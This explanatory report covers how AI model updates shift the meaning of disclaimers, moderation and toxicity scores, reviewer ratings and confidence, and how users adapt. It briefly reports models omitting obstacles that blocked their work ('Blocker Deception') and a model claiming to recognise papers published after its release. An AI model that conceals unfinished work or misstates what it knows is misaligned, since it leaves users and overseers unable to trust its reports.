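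Disclaimer rates also fell between snapshots of a single model. On mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never. Across all images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the rates they list for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

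Other studies have found far higher disclaimer rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both newer than any model Sharma and colleagues tested, included a disclaimer in every text answer about low back pain. The prompts differed, and the studies may not have counted the same phrases. Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts and counted the same phrases across versions, so their evidence of a decline is sound for those prompts. It doesn't establish how often people see disclaimers in general.

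### What a disclaimer tells the reader

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, and the test had 100 images at each level from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). GPT-4 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 34% of its answers about mammograms and to 52% of those about level-5 images. Level-5 images therefore accounted for 31% of its answers with a disclaimer and 15% of those without one. GPT-4.5 never gave a disclaimer, so level-5 images accounted for 20% of its answers without one, the same as their share of the test. A missing disclaimer was slightly reassuring with GPT-4 Turbo, but with GPT-4.5 it doesn't indicate whether an image is highly suspicious.

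A yes-or-no signal has no resolution if it always takes the same value, whether yes or no. In the back pain study, the models that gave a disclaimer with every text answer gave none when the question included an image, so within each kind of task the disclaimer could not distinguish one case from another. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adaptation is the useful part for judging risk, because an identical sentence on every answer would only remind users of the model's general limits.

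A disclaimer may also reflect how serious a case is rather than whether the answer is wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional patients who had urgent eye problems. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between how often its answers about a patient included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but users would have had little reason to treat a disclaimer as a sign of a dangerous answer.

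Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64 across models). Fewer warnings would be reasonable if they reflected fewer errors, but the correlation may exist only because newer models tend to be more accurate and also tend to give fewer disclaimers.

### When fewer warnings make silence less reassuring

Users learn from the absence of a warning as well as from its presence. Suppose a problem occurs in a share r of cases. The model warns about a share d of the cases that have a problem and, wrongly, about a share f of the cases that don't. The chance that a case without a warning has a problem is

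P(problem | no warning) = r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

This chance rises if d falls while r and f stay the same. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) sometimes meets an obstacle, such as a missing file, but never reports one that isn't there, so f is zero.

| Out of 1,000 tasks | Old version | New version, more omissions | New version, fewer obstacles |
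|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an obstacle | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Obstacles reported | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks with no report | 920 | 960 | 960 |
| Unreported obstacles | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Chance of an obstacle, given no report | 2.2% | 6.3% | 1.0% |

Every report is accurate in all three columns, so checking only the reports will show no change in their meaning. The logs of the two new versions also look the same, with 40 reports each. In one version, a task without a report is about three times as likely as before to have an obstacle, and in the other it is less than half as likely. To tell the versions apart, the operator has to inspect some tasks where the agent reported nothing, or give it tasks with known obstacles.

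OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which accompanied the models' release in November 2026, reports that in two tests both new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". It makes little difference to the person relying on the work whether the model concealed the obstacle or merely left it out.

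The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A customer could reasonably prefer them overall and still need to stop assuming that work is complete when the model doesn't say otherwise. OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. When a model mentions no unfinished work, the work may therefore be more likely to be complete in Codex than in a customer's own software, which lacks those instructions.

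The instructions worked, which suggests that the models often still detect the obstacle but mention it less readily. That would mainly be a change of origin, as if an obstacle now had to be more important before the models mentioned it. If the new models are also worse at choosing which obstacles to mention, the order would have changed too. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate these two changes.

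### Risk scores with a moving scale

OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that checks text and images for harmful content. For each category, such as harassment or violence, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. Developers can set their own thresholds on these scores, for example to send anything that scores above 0.6 for violence to a human reviewer.

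In its current guide, OpenAI says that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind the service, and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide's examples request `omni-moderation-latest`, so developers who copy them will get new behaviour without changing their code. Developers who use only the ready-made flags don't have to choose a threshold, but upgrades can also change what those flags catch.

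Some scores can be misread even when the moderation model stays the same. Several categories, including harassment and hate, apply only to text. If a developer sends only an image, the service returns 0 for these categories, and software may treat that as "no harassment found" even though the service never checked. The `category_applied_input_types` field lists which types of input each score covers.

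An update to the main model can also change the scores. OpenAI warns that a refusal or other cautious answer may be flagged if it discusses harmful content. GPT-5's safe completions often replace a one-line refusal with an explanation and general advice, which gives the moderation model more text to score. A company that runs the service on its model's answers could see more flags after such an update, even if the answers are safer and the moderation model hasn't changed.

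### Perspective API and the missing toxic comments

OpenAI's guide warns of changes but doesn't give their size. Researchers have measured the size of changes in an older service, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective scores how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and many studies have used it to measure how toxic language models are. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old text with Perspective and compared the results with the published scores.

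They mainly used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. RealToxicityPrompts had used Perspective to pick roughly 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both parts. By February 2023, Perspective's scores for the full sentences were no longer evenly spread across the scale.

| Perspective score | Sentences when published | Sentences in February 2023 |
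|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts dropped below the threshold and 232 rose above it. Because nearly all the crossings were downward, most of the change looks like a uniform downward shift in scores. But such a shift could not have raised the 232, so the order of some prompts changed too.

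Perspective also scores attributes such as threats and profanity, and these scores changed by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new distributions of each score, which was 0.189 for threats, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. A website that used several of these scores would have needed a separate correction for each.

The two sets of scores don't show which is closer to readers' own judgments of toxicity. Perspective's developers retrain it to fix weaknesses and biases, so many of the 10,000 prompts may have been false alarms. If so, a score above 0.5 became stronger evidence that a prompt was toxic. A score below 0.5 became slightly weaker evidence that a prompt wasn't toxic, or changed little, depending on how many of the prompts that fell below 0.5 really were toxic.

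Comparisons between language models were less reliable because their toxicity scores came from different dates. HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford, had tested 37 models and kept each one's toxicity results from when it was added. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs with Perspective. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. It had looked worse partly because an earlier version of Perspective had scored it. The results for recently added models stayed the same.

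Rescoring only part of the material can create a new error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many rescore the models' outputs but keep the published labels for the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the updated "toxic" group contains only the prompts that still score above 0.5, and models continue these with more toxic text.

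They found no announcement explaining the largest changes they saw. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, was only months old, and its main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. It still looked worse relative to the alternatives than before, because their figures had also fallen.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Users who want scores from both Perspective and its replacement on the same text have to collect the Perspective scores before it closes.

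### The same papers under two versions of Claude Opus

Ratings are easier to compare across versions because a researcher can give two versions the same items and instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used this method with papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference. Twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed the papers between 8 and 15 November 2026, after the first human reviews were public but before the conference made its decisions. The models had no web access and used the official form, which asks for a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The study counted a rating of 3 or 4 as an acceptance. Each model also estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions.

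The largest comparison used 183 randomly drawn papers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. Google's models showed almost the same drop on 60 of the random papers, from 68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Guo had registered the test in advance and set a drop of at least 25 points as the criterion. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain the result. When Guo reran the two Opus versions on a smaller set, one paper switched between accept and reject for each version.

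The accept share fell unevenly across Opus versions. On 24 papers, with a few exclusions, it was 82% for Opus 4.6, 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's models, it stayed between 0% and 29%.

Changing the instructions didn't remove the gap.

| Instructions | Accepted by Opus 4.6 | Accepted by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a request not to inflate or deflate scores | 82% | 12% |
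| Without that request | 95% | 21% |
| With the statement that about 30% of papers get in | 92% | 12% |
| With a one-line system prompt in place of Claude Code's | 57% | 12% |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where Guo told the models to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 accepted even more papers than before, and the number Opus 5.5 accepted did not change. Each review covers one paper, so a model can't count how many it has accepted, and neither version seems to have turned the 30% rate into a suitable standard for individual papers.

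The percentiles changed much less than the verdicts. On another 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73, while their accept shares were 58% and 14%. Most of the difference is therefore a shift in the cutoff for accepting a paper. Two runs of the same Opus version correlated more strongly, at 0.87 or 0.94, so the order of the papers also changed somewhat between versions. The two versions' top 30% by percentile shared about 12 of 17 papers.

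However, a correction for the change of origin would have to vary, because the gap between the two versions was 68 points on the first set of papers, 44 on the second and 14 on a set of 21 papers from the previous year's conference. An operator who measured the gap on the older papers would have badly underestimated it on the new ones.

### Swapping critiques between versions

A review involves at least two steps, finding strengths and weaknesses and then turning them into a rating. To separate these steps, Guo had both versions review the same paper, then removed every score and any sentence that mentioned acceptance, rejection or a recommendation. In fresh sessions, each version rated both edited reviews without seeing the paper.

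The change in accept share between versions has three parts. The critique part is the change when the newer version's critique replaces the older one's and the scorer stays the same. The scorer part is the change when the newer version replaces the older one as scorer and the critique stays the same. The verdict part is the remainder, which is the change in the gap between a version's accept share in its own reviews and its accept share when it later rates only its own critiques. On 79 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 65% in its reviews and 28% when it saw only its critiques, a gap of 37 points. Opus 5.5 accepted 14% and 7%, a gap of 7 points. The verdict part is therefore 7 − 37 = −30 points.

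| Versions compared | Papers | Total change | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |

For Claude and Gemini, much of the drop came from the written critiques. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 35% to 38% of papers based on Opus 4.6's critiques but only 1% based on Opus 5.5's. Harsher wording explains only part of this difference, because a drop of 24 points remained after Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language that kept each technical point.

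Opus 5.5 also listed more weaknesses in the rewritten critiques, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's weaknesses and 87% of Opus 4.6's. If that check is reliable, most of the extra weaknesses are real. Readers who had learned to treat a dozen weaknesses as a bad sign would need to adjust, because almost any paper may now get that many.

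The scorer part is less dependable because it varies with what the scorer is given. On 22 papers, Opus 5.5 accepted 17 points more than Opus 4.6 when both rated the same critiques without the papers, and 14 points fewer when both could also read them. So neither version was consistently stricter, even for one pair of models and one kind of document.

The two product lines also reached similar accept shares in different ways. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while the cutoff for later Opus versions was between the 52nd and 58th. The two Gemini models had similar cutoffs, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the newer model placed papers lower, with a median of 56.5 instead of 75.

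### A four-point scale with two points in use

The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers of the same papers used these middle ratings 60 times out of 72. A model's version largely determined which of the two it usually gave. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to 18 of 22 papers, and Opus 5.5 gave a 2 to 21 of 24. Readers could therefore learn more about a paper from a 3 by Opus 5.5, which rarely gave one, than from a 3 by Opus 4.6.

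This lack of resolution can hide information a model still has. On papers from the 2026 conference with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, while its percentiles had an AUROC of 0.72. These papers were public, but in a separate memory test GPT-6 Astra recognised none of 60 decided papers from their titles.

Guo found that another signal had changed meaning. Some reviews of decided papers included a statement that the model recognised the paper. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 papers whose reviews included this statement, although its record on similar papers predicted about 5 acceptances. Opus 5.5 included the statement for 14 papers and accepted 5 of them, as its record predicted. In Opus 4.6's reviews, the statement was a warning that something other than the paper's content might have affected the rating.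 It was also often doubtful, because Opus 4.6 included it in reviews of 19 new submissions that first appeared online months after the model's release.

These results don't show which Opus version gives better ratings. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews for ICLR 2027, a share between those of the two versions. But human ratings are a noisy standard, since one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two across the conference. Guo has registered further tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

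### Three pairs of open models

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer models are simply harsher, as Guo's results might suggest, using open models whose weights they could hold fixed. They had adjacent versions from three model families rate 348 research proposals with the same prompt. The proposals were derived from conference submissions and had soundness scores from human reviewers. Forty-eight served as anchors, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The table covers only proposals that were not anchors. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

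| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, could be zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Rank agreement | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Points of that beyond rerun noise | 12 | 35 | 14 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Main kind of change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

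Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the other proposals. Its ranking changed a little more than it does between two runs of one version, so the change was not purely a uniform shift towards leniency.

Gemma 4 looked 0.30 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but outside them the average shift was small and may have been zero. That average was small because large shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did. Gemma 4 may well be the better judge, but an operator can't substitute it for Gemma 3 just by moving a threshold.

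Pushing low scores down and high scores up could produce the same pattern without changing the order. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones would capture this stretching, so Zhang and Yang fitted one to all the proposals outside the anchors. Nearly all the differences between individual proposals remained. The spread of the differences fell from 1.33 to 1.29 points for Gemma (3%) and from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen (7%). Some of the remaining spread is random variation between runs, which no conversion can remove. But Gemma's top 30% changed far more between versions than between runs, so much of its reordering came from the update.

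Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, although its average score alone would suggest only that it had become more lenient. The distinctions were lost at the last step, when the model assigned a score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones, and it did better on that task than its predecessor.

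Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. On the anchors, the share of proposals given the most common score fell from 90% to 65% at the usual settings. After the same update, the model judged 48 samples of computer code more leniently but still distinguished good code from bad. A customer using Mistral to review code could have upgraded by changing only the threshold, while one using it to select research proposals would have lost the ability to rank them.

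Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions disagreed because one knew more about the subject. They gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions identical facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. Differences in knowledge of basic facts therefore did not explain the gap. However, the facts deliberately left out judgements of quality, so a difference in expert knowledge of what makes research sound could still explain part of it.

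Two later comparisons through commercial APIs also went in opposite directions, so a customer can't tell from the release date whether a newer model will be stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the full set of proposals. DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model on the anchors, though these are product tiers rather than successive versions.

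### Relevance judgements under two prompts

Search engineers use language models to judge how relevant a passage is to a query. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared grades from successive versions of several models with human grades, on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and another had the model answer a set of questions about the passage first.

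The effect of an update could depend on the prompt. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-based prompt. With the direct prompt, the correlation with the human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. This suggests that the update mostly shifted the origin of the grading scale, so that many passages moved to a neighbouring grade but stayed in roughly the same order.

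These updates also caused negative flips. With the direct prompt, GPT-5 mini got 28% of all judgements wrong where GPT-4o mini had been right, losing about half of the older model's correct judgements. Although Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often overall than version 3.1, 5.7% of its judgements were new errors. Smaller updates could cause far fewer negative flips, such as 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

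Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions being compared, read the reasoning behind each new error by the Gemini Flash models and classify its cause. With the question-based prompt, 18.3% of the errors came from a sound assessment followed by a grade that contradicted it. In those cases, as with Mistral, the written reasoning was more reliable than the number.

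## What happens to users and systems adapted to the old version

People who work with a model for a while form what psychologists call a mental model of it. They learn where it tends to be right and where it tends to fail, and they check its answers accordingly. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how an update can make this mental model outdated. For example, a doctor accepts a diagnostic system's result for one patient. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor can't assume that the new diagnosis is better, because a newer version can be wrong where the old one was right. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update changed the system's behaviour.

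### A more accurate model in a less accurate team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can improve an AI system and still worsen the decisions people make with it. The danger comes from negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, because users have learned to accept the system's answer in those cases.

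In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads 1,000 scans with an AI system's help: 800 routine scans, 100 of patients with a rare disease and 100 of children. Alone, the doctor is right on 90% of each kind. The old version is right on 98% of routine and children's scans but only 20% of rare-disease scans, so the doctor has learned to ignore it on those. The new version is right on 98% of rare-disease scans but only 60% of children's scans.

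| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Doctor and AI together | 97.2% | 93.4% | 97.2% |

At first the doctor still ignores the AI where it has become reliable and accepts it on children's scans, where it has become unreliable. The harm occurs until the doctor learns to ignore it on children's scans instead, after which the team performs as well as it did before the update. Hatherley reports the same pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where team performance dropped sharply after an update and eventually returned to its earlier level.

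Bansal and colleagues also tested standard learning algorithms on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the resulting updates were not compatible with users' experience. Penalizing new errors during retraining made the updates more compatible, with some loss of accuracy. They studied systems that make recommendations about one kind of case. A chatbot's users ask about many subjects, so they may take longer to learn where it makes new errors.

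### Relearning depends on feedback

Users must find out which answers were wrong before they can revise their mental model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 hard questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to always, half the time or never argue for the right answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%.

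Participants' reliance tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This is a problem when a model has just become less reliable. In much everyday use nobody tells users the correct answer, so they may go on trusting "90% sure" as much as they did before, indefinitely.

Even immediate feedback often doesn't change people's opinions of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI was right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. The more strongly the outcome contradicted a participant's earlier belief, the more likely the rating was to change. Biswas and colleagues point out that an unchanged rating doesn't prove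 the participant learned nothing, because people may round their ratings or not bother to report a small change of mind.

A modest shift in a signal gives users little evidence that its meaning has changed. If answers marked "90%" go from being right 90% of the time to 80%, a user who sees twenty of them will see four errors on average instead of two. But the old version would have produced four or more errors in about 13% of such batches, so one batch of twenty is little reason to suspect a change.

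### Double correction

Suppose a user has learned that a model is right on only 70% of its "90% sure" answers. Checking an answer takes 10 minutes, and using a wrong one wastes an hour. Skipping the check would lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes per answer on average, so the user sensibly checks every answer. The developer then fixes the calibration, and 90% of these answers are now right. The user still reads "90%" as 70%, correcting for overconfidence that the developer has already removed, and keeps checking, although skipping would now lose only 6 minutes per answer on average. Over 100 answers, the user spends 1,000 minutes checking to avoid losing 600.

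People quickly learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), reported in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots. On each trial, they saw an AI's guess at the most common colour and its stated confidence, judged whether the guess was right, and then learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, participants' judgements were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, while the share of the AI's mistakes they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. With an underconfident AI, the share of right judgements rose from 62% to 88%.

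The effect of a switch can be calculated from this simulated AI's settings. The best rule was to accept answers at 75% confidence or more from the overconfident AI, and at 50% or more from the standard one. A user who had fully learned the 75% rule and then unknowingly received the standard AI would reject 58% of its right answers. That user would judge answers correctly 71% of the time, compared with 97% for someone using the best rule. In the opposite switch, a user who kept the 50% rule would accept half of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and judge correctly about 75% of the time.

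A discount learned at one confidence level can also spill over to others. Li and Steyvers model a person's reading of confidence as

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right, b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the stated number. If a user comes to read 90% as 70% by lowering b alone, with w at 1, then b is about −1.35. The same user will read 80% as 51%. After the developer fixes the calibration, this user will treat an answer with an 80% chance of being right as a coin toss.

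Some changes are much harder for people to learn than discounting stated confidence. When Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that high confidence went with wrong answers, 44% of participants had failed to adapt by the end of the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

If nobody mentions the update, even an ideal learner adjusts slowly, and more experience with the old version makes the adjustment slower. The ideal-learner benchmark that Biswas and colleagues used treats a model's accuracy as fixed and pools old and new evidence. Suppose a user has seen 100 answers given with 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, before the developer fixes the calibration. After 50 new answers, 45 of them right, the pooled estimate is 115/150, or 77%. After 200 new answers with the same accuracy, it is 83%. A user who had seen only ten of the old answers, seven of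 them right, would reach 87% after 50 new ones.

Too little trust in an updated model is easier to correct than too much, as long as the user keeps checking its answers and can see that most are now right. A user who trusts the model too much stops checking, and so doesn't see its errors.

### Responses to alarms

People may also act on a warning about as often as it has proved true. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* describes this pattern, called probability matching, in a simpler task. If a green light comes on 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, people who match predict green about 70% of the time, although always predicting green would be right more often.

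A reviewer who kept investigating the same share of a model's warnings after an update would miss more real problems if more of the warnings were real. Suppose 70 of every 100 warnings are real and the reviewer investigates 70, chosen at random. On average, the reviewer finds 49 real problems and misses 21. If a new version raises the number of real warnings to 90 and the reviewer still investigates 70, the reviewer finds 63 on average and misses 27.

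Not everyone responds this way. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses the possibility that matching arises because people look for patterns or expect the odds to change. People who expect change might adjust sooner after an update if they see whether the warnings were correct.

The kind of error a warning makes can matter more than its overall reliability. In one driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings helped drivers detect hazards about 400 milliseconds faster, even when the warnings were only 80% reliable. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings didn't help drivers at any level of reliability. False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because hazards also occurred at a different rate in the second experiment. Still, two model versions whose warnings are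 right equally often may not be equally useful.

### Distrust after a few confident errors

A fault can affect users after the developer has fixed it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 questions correctly. Participants saw the AI's stated confidence and learned the result after each bet. For some, the confidence was reasonable throughout. For others, after ten normal questions, the AI gave a run of wrong answers with at least 70% confidence and then returned to normal. The table shows four of the six run lengths they tested.

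| Confident errors in the run | Earned afterwards | Average bet, to question 40 → later | Correct judgements, to question 40 → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ → 6.8¢ | 92% → 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ → 6.4¢ | 87% → 88% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ → 5.3¢ | 86% → 90% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ → 5.8¢ | 72% → 84% |

After five confident errors, participants' ability to tell when the AI was right recovered almost to the control group's level, but they still bet less on it. When the errors came only in maths or only in trivia, bets on the other topic also fell, by a little over half as much.

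Underconfidence also reduced users' earnings. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave another group five right answers with confidence of 40% or less. This group later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption. The sessions averaged about seven minutes, and distrust might fade when people use a system only occasionally. But the results suggest that withdrawing a faulty release may not immediately restore the trust people had in its predecessor.

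### Wording, length and what readers believe

Most people see only a model's text, and they are poor at judging from it how likely the model is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They used AUROC to compare how well these estimates and the model's token probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the token probabilities scored 0.751 and the readers' estimates scored 0.589. The results for the other two models were similar.

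Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them spot errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. An update that makes answers longer could therefore raise users' trust even if accuracy and stated confidence stay the same.

Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. They then simulated a model that matched its wording to its token probabilities, by keeping only the estimates from readers who had seen the matching phrase. The remaining estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This benefit lasts only while the token probabilities mean what they did when the cut-offs between phrases were set.

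People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) updated an AI midway through a series of decisions about poisonous mushrooms or risky loans. They changed only its explanations and gave every group the same recommendations. Participants noticed the change. On loans, where they had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust rose or fell with how well the new explanations matched that knowledge. Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that participants followed the advice more or less often. A survey after an update may therefore show a change in trust when reliance has stayed the same, and it could presumably also miss a change in reliance.

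### Whether people notice a harmful update

Users often assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people who corrected a software agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants compared the old agent with an updated one and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

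When an update was harmful overall, people who compared both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. People who compared them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The first group saw a fair demonstration, but on a board where the damage might not show. Someone who tries a new language model on a few familiar questions could miss damage in much the same way.

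Chatbot users notice some changes between versions. *The Day My Chatbot Changed (2026)* linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the versions they described, and found that reviewers often judged a new version against earlier ones. Content filtering was a recurring complaint. Such reviews come from people annoyed enough to write, so they are likely to reveal unwanted refusals sooner than a less noticeable drop in the reliability of the model's stated confidence.

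Users who notice that an AI is miscalibrated may still adjust in the wrong direction. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust (2024)*, people given help judging an AI's calibration trusted its predictions less, whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Lower trust is reasonable when the AI is overconfident, but an underconfident AI is right more often than its stated confidence implies, so the correct adjustment is upward.

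### Variance and the signal that disappeared

Software rules reflect what engineers knew about a signal when they wrote them. Variance, a content-moderation company, used GPT-4o to decide whether material broke a customer's rules. The probability of the model's output helped identify false positives, harmless items the model had flagged by mistake. When Variance moved to GPT-4.1-mini, this signal vanished. Attempts to recover it failed, and the company had to replace it with other safeguards.

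This is a loss of resolution, so moving the threshold could not have helped. A replacement needs information from another source, such as a second model or a human check. The failure is also easy to miss, because a field full of uninformative numbers causes no error. By contrast, dependent software is likely to fail visibly when a provider stops returning token probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

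The cause is unknown. In a discussion of *Alignment is not free* (2025) on the programmers' forum Hacker News, mlin4589, who wrote the company's post, suggested that post-training had damaged the model's calibration, as it had for GPT-4, but called this speculation and "more of a hunch", and also wondered about the effect of distillation. GPT-4.1-mini also differs from GPT-4o in size and generation, so comparing the two can't isolate one cause. The company's experience shows that a customer can lose a useful signal in what looks like a routine model change, though the signal may still be present for other tasks.

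### Routing rules and review queues

Many systems use confidence to decide which model or person handles a case next. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a day to a small model. If the small model's confidence is high enough, its answer goes straight to the customer. Otherwise, the request goes to a larger model, and human reviewers check that model's answer. The company then updates only the small model.

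| | Old small model | New small model |
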